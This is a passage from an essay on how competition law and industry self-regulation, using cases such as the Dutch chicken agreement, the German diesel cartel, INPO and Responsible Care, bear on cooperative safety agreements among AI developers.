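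ACM asked more than 1,600 people to choose between products that differed in price and animal welfare, such as an ordinary chicken at €8 a kilogram and a slower-growing one at €10. From their choices, it estimated that shoppers would pay 82 cents a kilogram more for the new standard. *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015) reports that the standard would add €1.46 a kilogram to costs, so shoppers would lose 64 cents a kilogram if producers passed on the full cost. ACM rejected the agreement in January 2015.

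The calculation includes the chickens' welfare only as far as shoppers are willing to pay for it. A reform that greatly helped the birds would fail if shoppers didn't know about it, and van der Veer warns that competition law could favour popular causes over equally worthwhile ones that few people have heard of. Inderst and other economists working with the same survey data argue that an agreement can also change social norms, so that people value better chicken more once everyone is buying it, which a survey taken beforehand would not measure.

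ACM also doubted that supermarkets needed an agreement, because they already sold free-range and organic chicken. Van der Veer found this unconvincing because those were niche products for shoppers who cared less about price, and a supermarket that acted alone in replacing its cheapest chicken could lose many customers.

Later events mostly supported ACM. After it blocked the agreement, supermarkets and producers started their own schemes, and virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came to exceed the agreement's standard, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*. ACM was assessing the effects of its own decision, and the public argument over the agreement may have encouraged the change. But the supermarkets evidently could improve without an agreement. Shoppers can read a welfare label, so a supermarket gets some credit for doing better,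 whereas AI developers get less credit for safety that their customers can't see.

### What the 2023 guidelines count

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors now recognise three kinds of benefit, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) lists:

- **Individual use value.** The product is better for its buyer, like a washing machine that uses less electricity.
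- **Individual non-use value.** Buyers value what their purchase does for others, like the 82 cents for happier chickens.
- **Collective benefits.** A wider group gains whether or not buyers care about it, as with cleaner air.

Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* explains that collective benefits count only if their recipients include the buyers or substantially overlap with them. The buyers must also be fully compensated for their losses, according to the law firm Stibbe's guide, *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*. The British and Dutch authorities are more generous and may consider benefits to society as a whole.

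Under these rules, the invented testing agreement described earlier would fail. It cost users $15 billion a year and spared the public $30 billion in harm. Users made up a third of the population, so they received about $10 billion of that benefit, which is less than they lost. If users made up two thirds of the population and lost the same amount, they would receive $20 billion and the agreement would pass, although the public's total gain would be the same.

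The European approach therefore works well for products that nearly everybody buys, but badly when the people in danger are mostly not customers, which is when companies left to themselves do too little. An AI developer could not justify higher prices in Germany by protecting hospitals in Africa.

The guidelines also give some protection to sustainability standards that meet six conditions. Two of these require that all interested competitors can take part in developing the standard and that companies remain free to exceed it. It is uncertain whether AI safety would count as sustainability, but these two conditions would suit a common testing standard well.

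### German carmakers: a minimum that became a maximum

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaner diesel cars. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A car can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, but removing more requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies discussed the technology at regular meetings between 2009 and 2014 and assured each other that they wouldn't clean the exhaust better than the law required, although they could have.

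The carmakers avoided the expense of competing to make cleaner cars. Their customers lost the chance to buy a less polluting car, as the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, pointed out in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). People who lived near busy roads breathed dirtier air than they might have, whether or not they drove. Nobody put a figure on these losses, because the Commission considered the agreement harmful by its nature and did not have to prove its effects.

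Volkswagen's fine was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. This reward for confessing makes a secret agreement harder to sustain, since each member knows that another could escape punishment by reporting it first.

Some of the cooperation between these companies was legal. They had standardised the filler opening of the AdBlue tank, discussed quality standards for the liquid and developed dosing software together, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). These arrangements made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any car could clean its exhaust. A shared test for dangerous AI models resembles the standard filler opening, while an agreement among developers to test no more than the law requires resembles the cartel.

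The decision matters even more for proposals to slow AI down. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), and it reduced all the fines by 20%, partly because the case was new. The American lawsuit over pollution controls had settled without a ruling on such restrictions. AI developers could argue that they were slowing capabilities to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers held back the safety improvement itself. But a joint limit on the pace of AI is still a restriction on technical development, so in Europe the developers would probably have to prove that their users received a fair share of the benefit.

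### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American nuclear operators responded within months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced plant staff, visit every plant to look for weaknesses and rate its performance.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute through well over one hundred interviews. In *Hostages of Each Other*, he describes appalling safety practices before the accident and dramatic improvement after it, and he regards INPO as a powerful force behind the change. The title refers to the operators' shared reputation. Voters frightened by an accident at one plant were unlikely to care that a different company ran the next one, so a careful operator could lose its business through another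 company's mistake.

The operators were also tied together financially. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that this made them each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is not voluntary in practice.

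Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990, and the average American reactor's output rose from 56% of its maximum in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Operators therefore earned more from the same plants, which helped to pay for the inspections, and people nearby were probably safer. How much customers gained is less clear, because many paid regulated prices that already covered the operators' costs. Nobody can credit INPO with all of this improvement, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident and stronger companies bought some of the weaker plants.

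INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, so plant managers can admit problems without the press reporting them. But people living nearby can't find out how their plant scored.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care to repair the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association did little to punish those that fell short.

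An industry self-regulation programme can attract companies with poor records, because they have more to gain from a respected label than companies with good records. After joining, they can leave the expensive improvements to the other members. Lenox (2004) discusses both problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with non-members. They studied about 1,500 companies up to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

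Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If members have older plants that are harder to clean up, they may improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that affect a plant's pollution only by affecting whether its company joins. One such factor was the characteristics of the company's other plants.

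One study found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that the chosen factors have no direct effect on pollution, which nobody can fully prove. Still, two studies with different methods failed to find the benefit that the industry had promised.

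The same economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Members probably kept the promises that also served their own interests, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while legal pollution mainly harms the neighbours.

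This suggests that AI developers are more likely to keep a promise to stop their agents from damaging the developers' own systems than a promise to protect strangers from misuse. The public would need more outside enforcement of the promise to protect strangers.

### Why an outside regulator matters

An industry body usually has few ways to punish its members. If it expels a company, it loses its influence over that company and may face an antitrust claim. Suppose a plant can save $50 million by putting off repairs and would lose $10 million in reputation if its association expelled it. The plant will put off the repairs unless it faces a larger penalty. A 25% chance that a regulator would also close the plant, at a cost of $200 million, is enough to change the decision.

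INPO benefited from having such a regulator behind it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner took the problems seriously only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

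Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, drew a similar conclusion from a wider range of programmes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. Responsible Care eventually introduced outside checks too. In 2002 the industry told critics that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added outside verification of security, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005.

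The evidence on voluntary programmes in general is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. The favourable studies they cite examined a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which could also regulate the participating companies. This is consistent with King's conclusion but does not prove it.

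### What carries over to AI

AI developers currently resemble the chemical companies of the 1990s more than they resemble nuclear operators.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Industry inspectors and a federal regulator | Mostly the members themselves | Mostly the developers; outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| Penalty for carelessness | Dearer insurance, or closure | Little from the programme itself | Small state fines; possibly large lawsuits |
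| Who else pays for an accident | All operators, by law | The industry, through its reputation | Rivals, if stricter rules follow |
| Can a company stay out? | Hardly, because of insurance | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows could change without much new technology. A law could make the largest developers share the cost of damage that one of them can't pay for, as nuclear operators do. Each would then have a financial reason to insist on inspecting the others. Contributions would have to depend on company size, because having to insure much larger companies would discourage small ones from joining the market.

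**AI changes much faster than washing machines.** The washing-machine companies could use efficiency classes that the EU had already defined, and the Commission expected no machine to improve much on class A in the medium term. A minimum standard therefore prevented very little innovation and could stay the same for years. A list of forbidden AI capabilities might be out of date within months. INPO offers a better model in this respect, because its inspectors examine how people run a plant and can adapt their questions when the equipment changes. Outside evaluators could do the same at AI companies. Any exemption from competition law should also expire quickly, as the washing-machine exemption did in December 2001, less than two years after the decision.

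**The harms from AI are far more uncertain.** ACM could multiply kilograms of pollution by a price that other agencies already used. Estimates of the probability of a disaster caused by AI differ by a factor of at least ten. ACM also put the burden of proof on the companies, so it would not resolve uncertainty in their favour. That is sensible when a mistake adds a little to electricity bills and the authority can reconsider later. Under the same rule, AI developers could almost never justify a joint slowdown, since they can't verify the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. A legislature does not have to meet that standard of proof, and it can also consider people who never buy the product.

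**Foreign rivals can undo the benefit.** Imports supplied only 5–7% of Europe's washing machines, and the agreement covered almost all the rest. American nuclear operators did not have to worry about careless foreign operators opening plants nearby. AI developers face competitors abroad whose models anyone can download. The Dutch coal plants are the closest comparison, because emissions avoided in the Netherlands could reappear in another country. If American developers slow down and some of their customers, researchers and investors move to less careful companies, part of the risk moves with them. If a slowdown prevented $30 billion of expected harm at participating developers but added $20 billion elsewhere, the public would gain only $10 billion, and users would lose as much as if no risk had moved.
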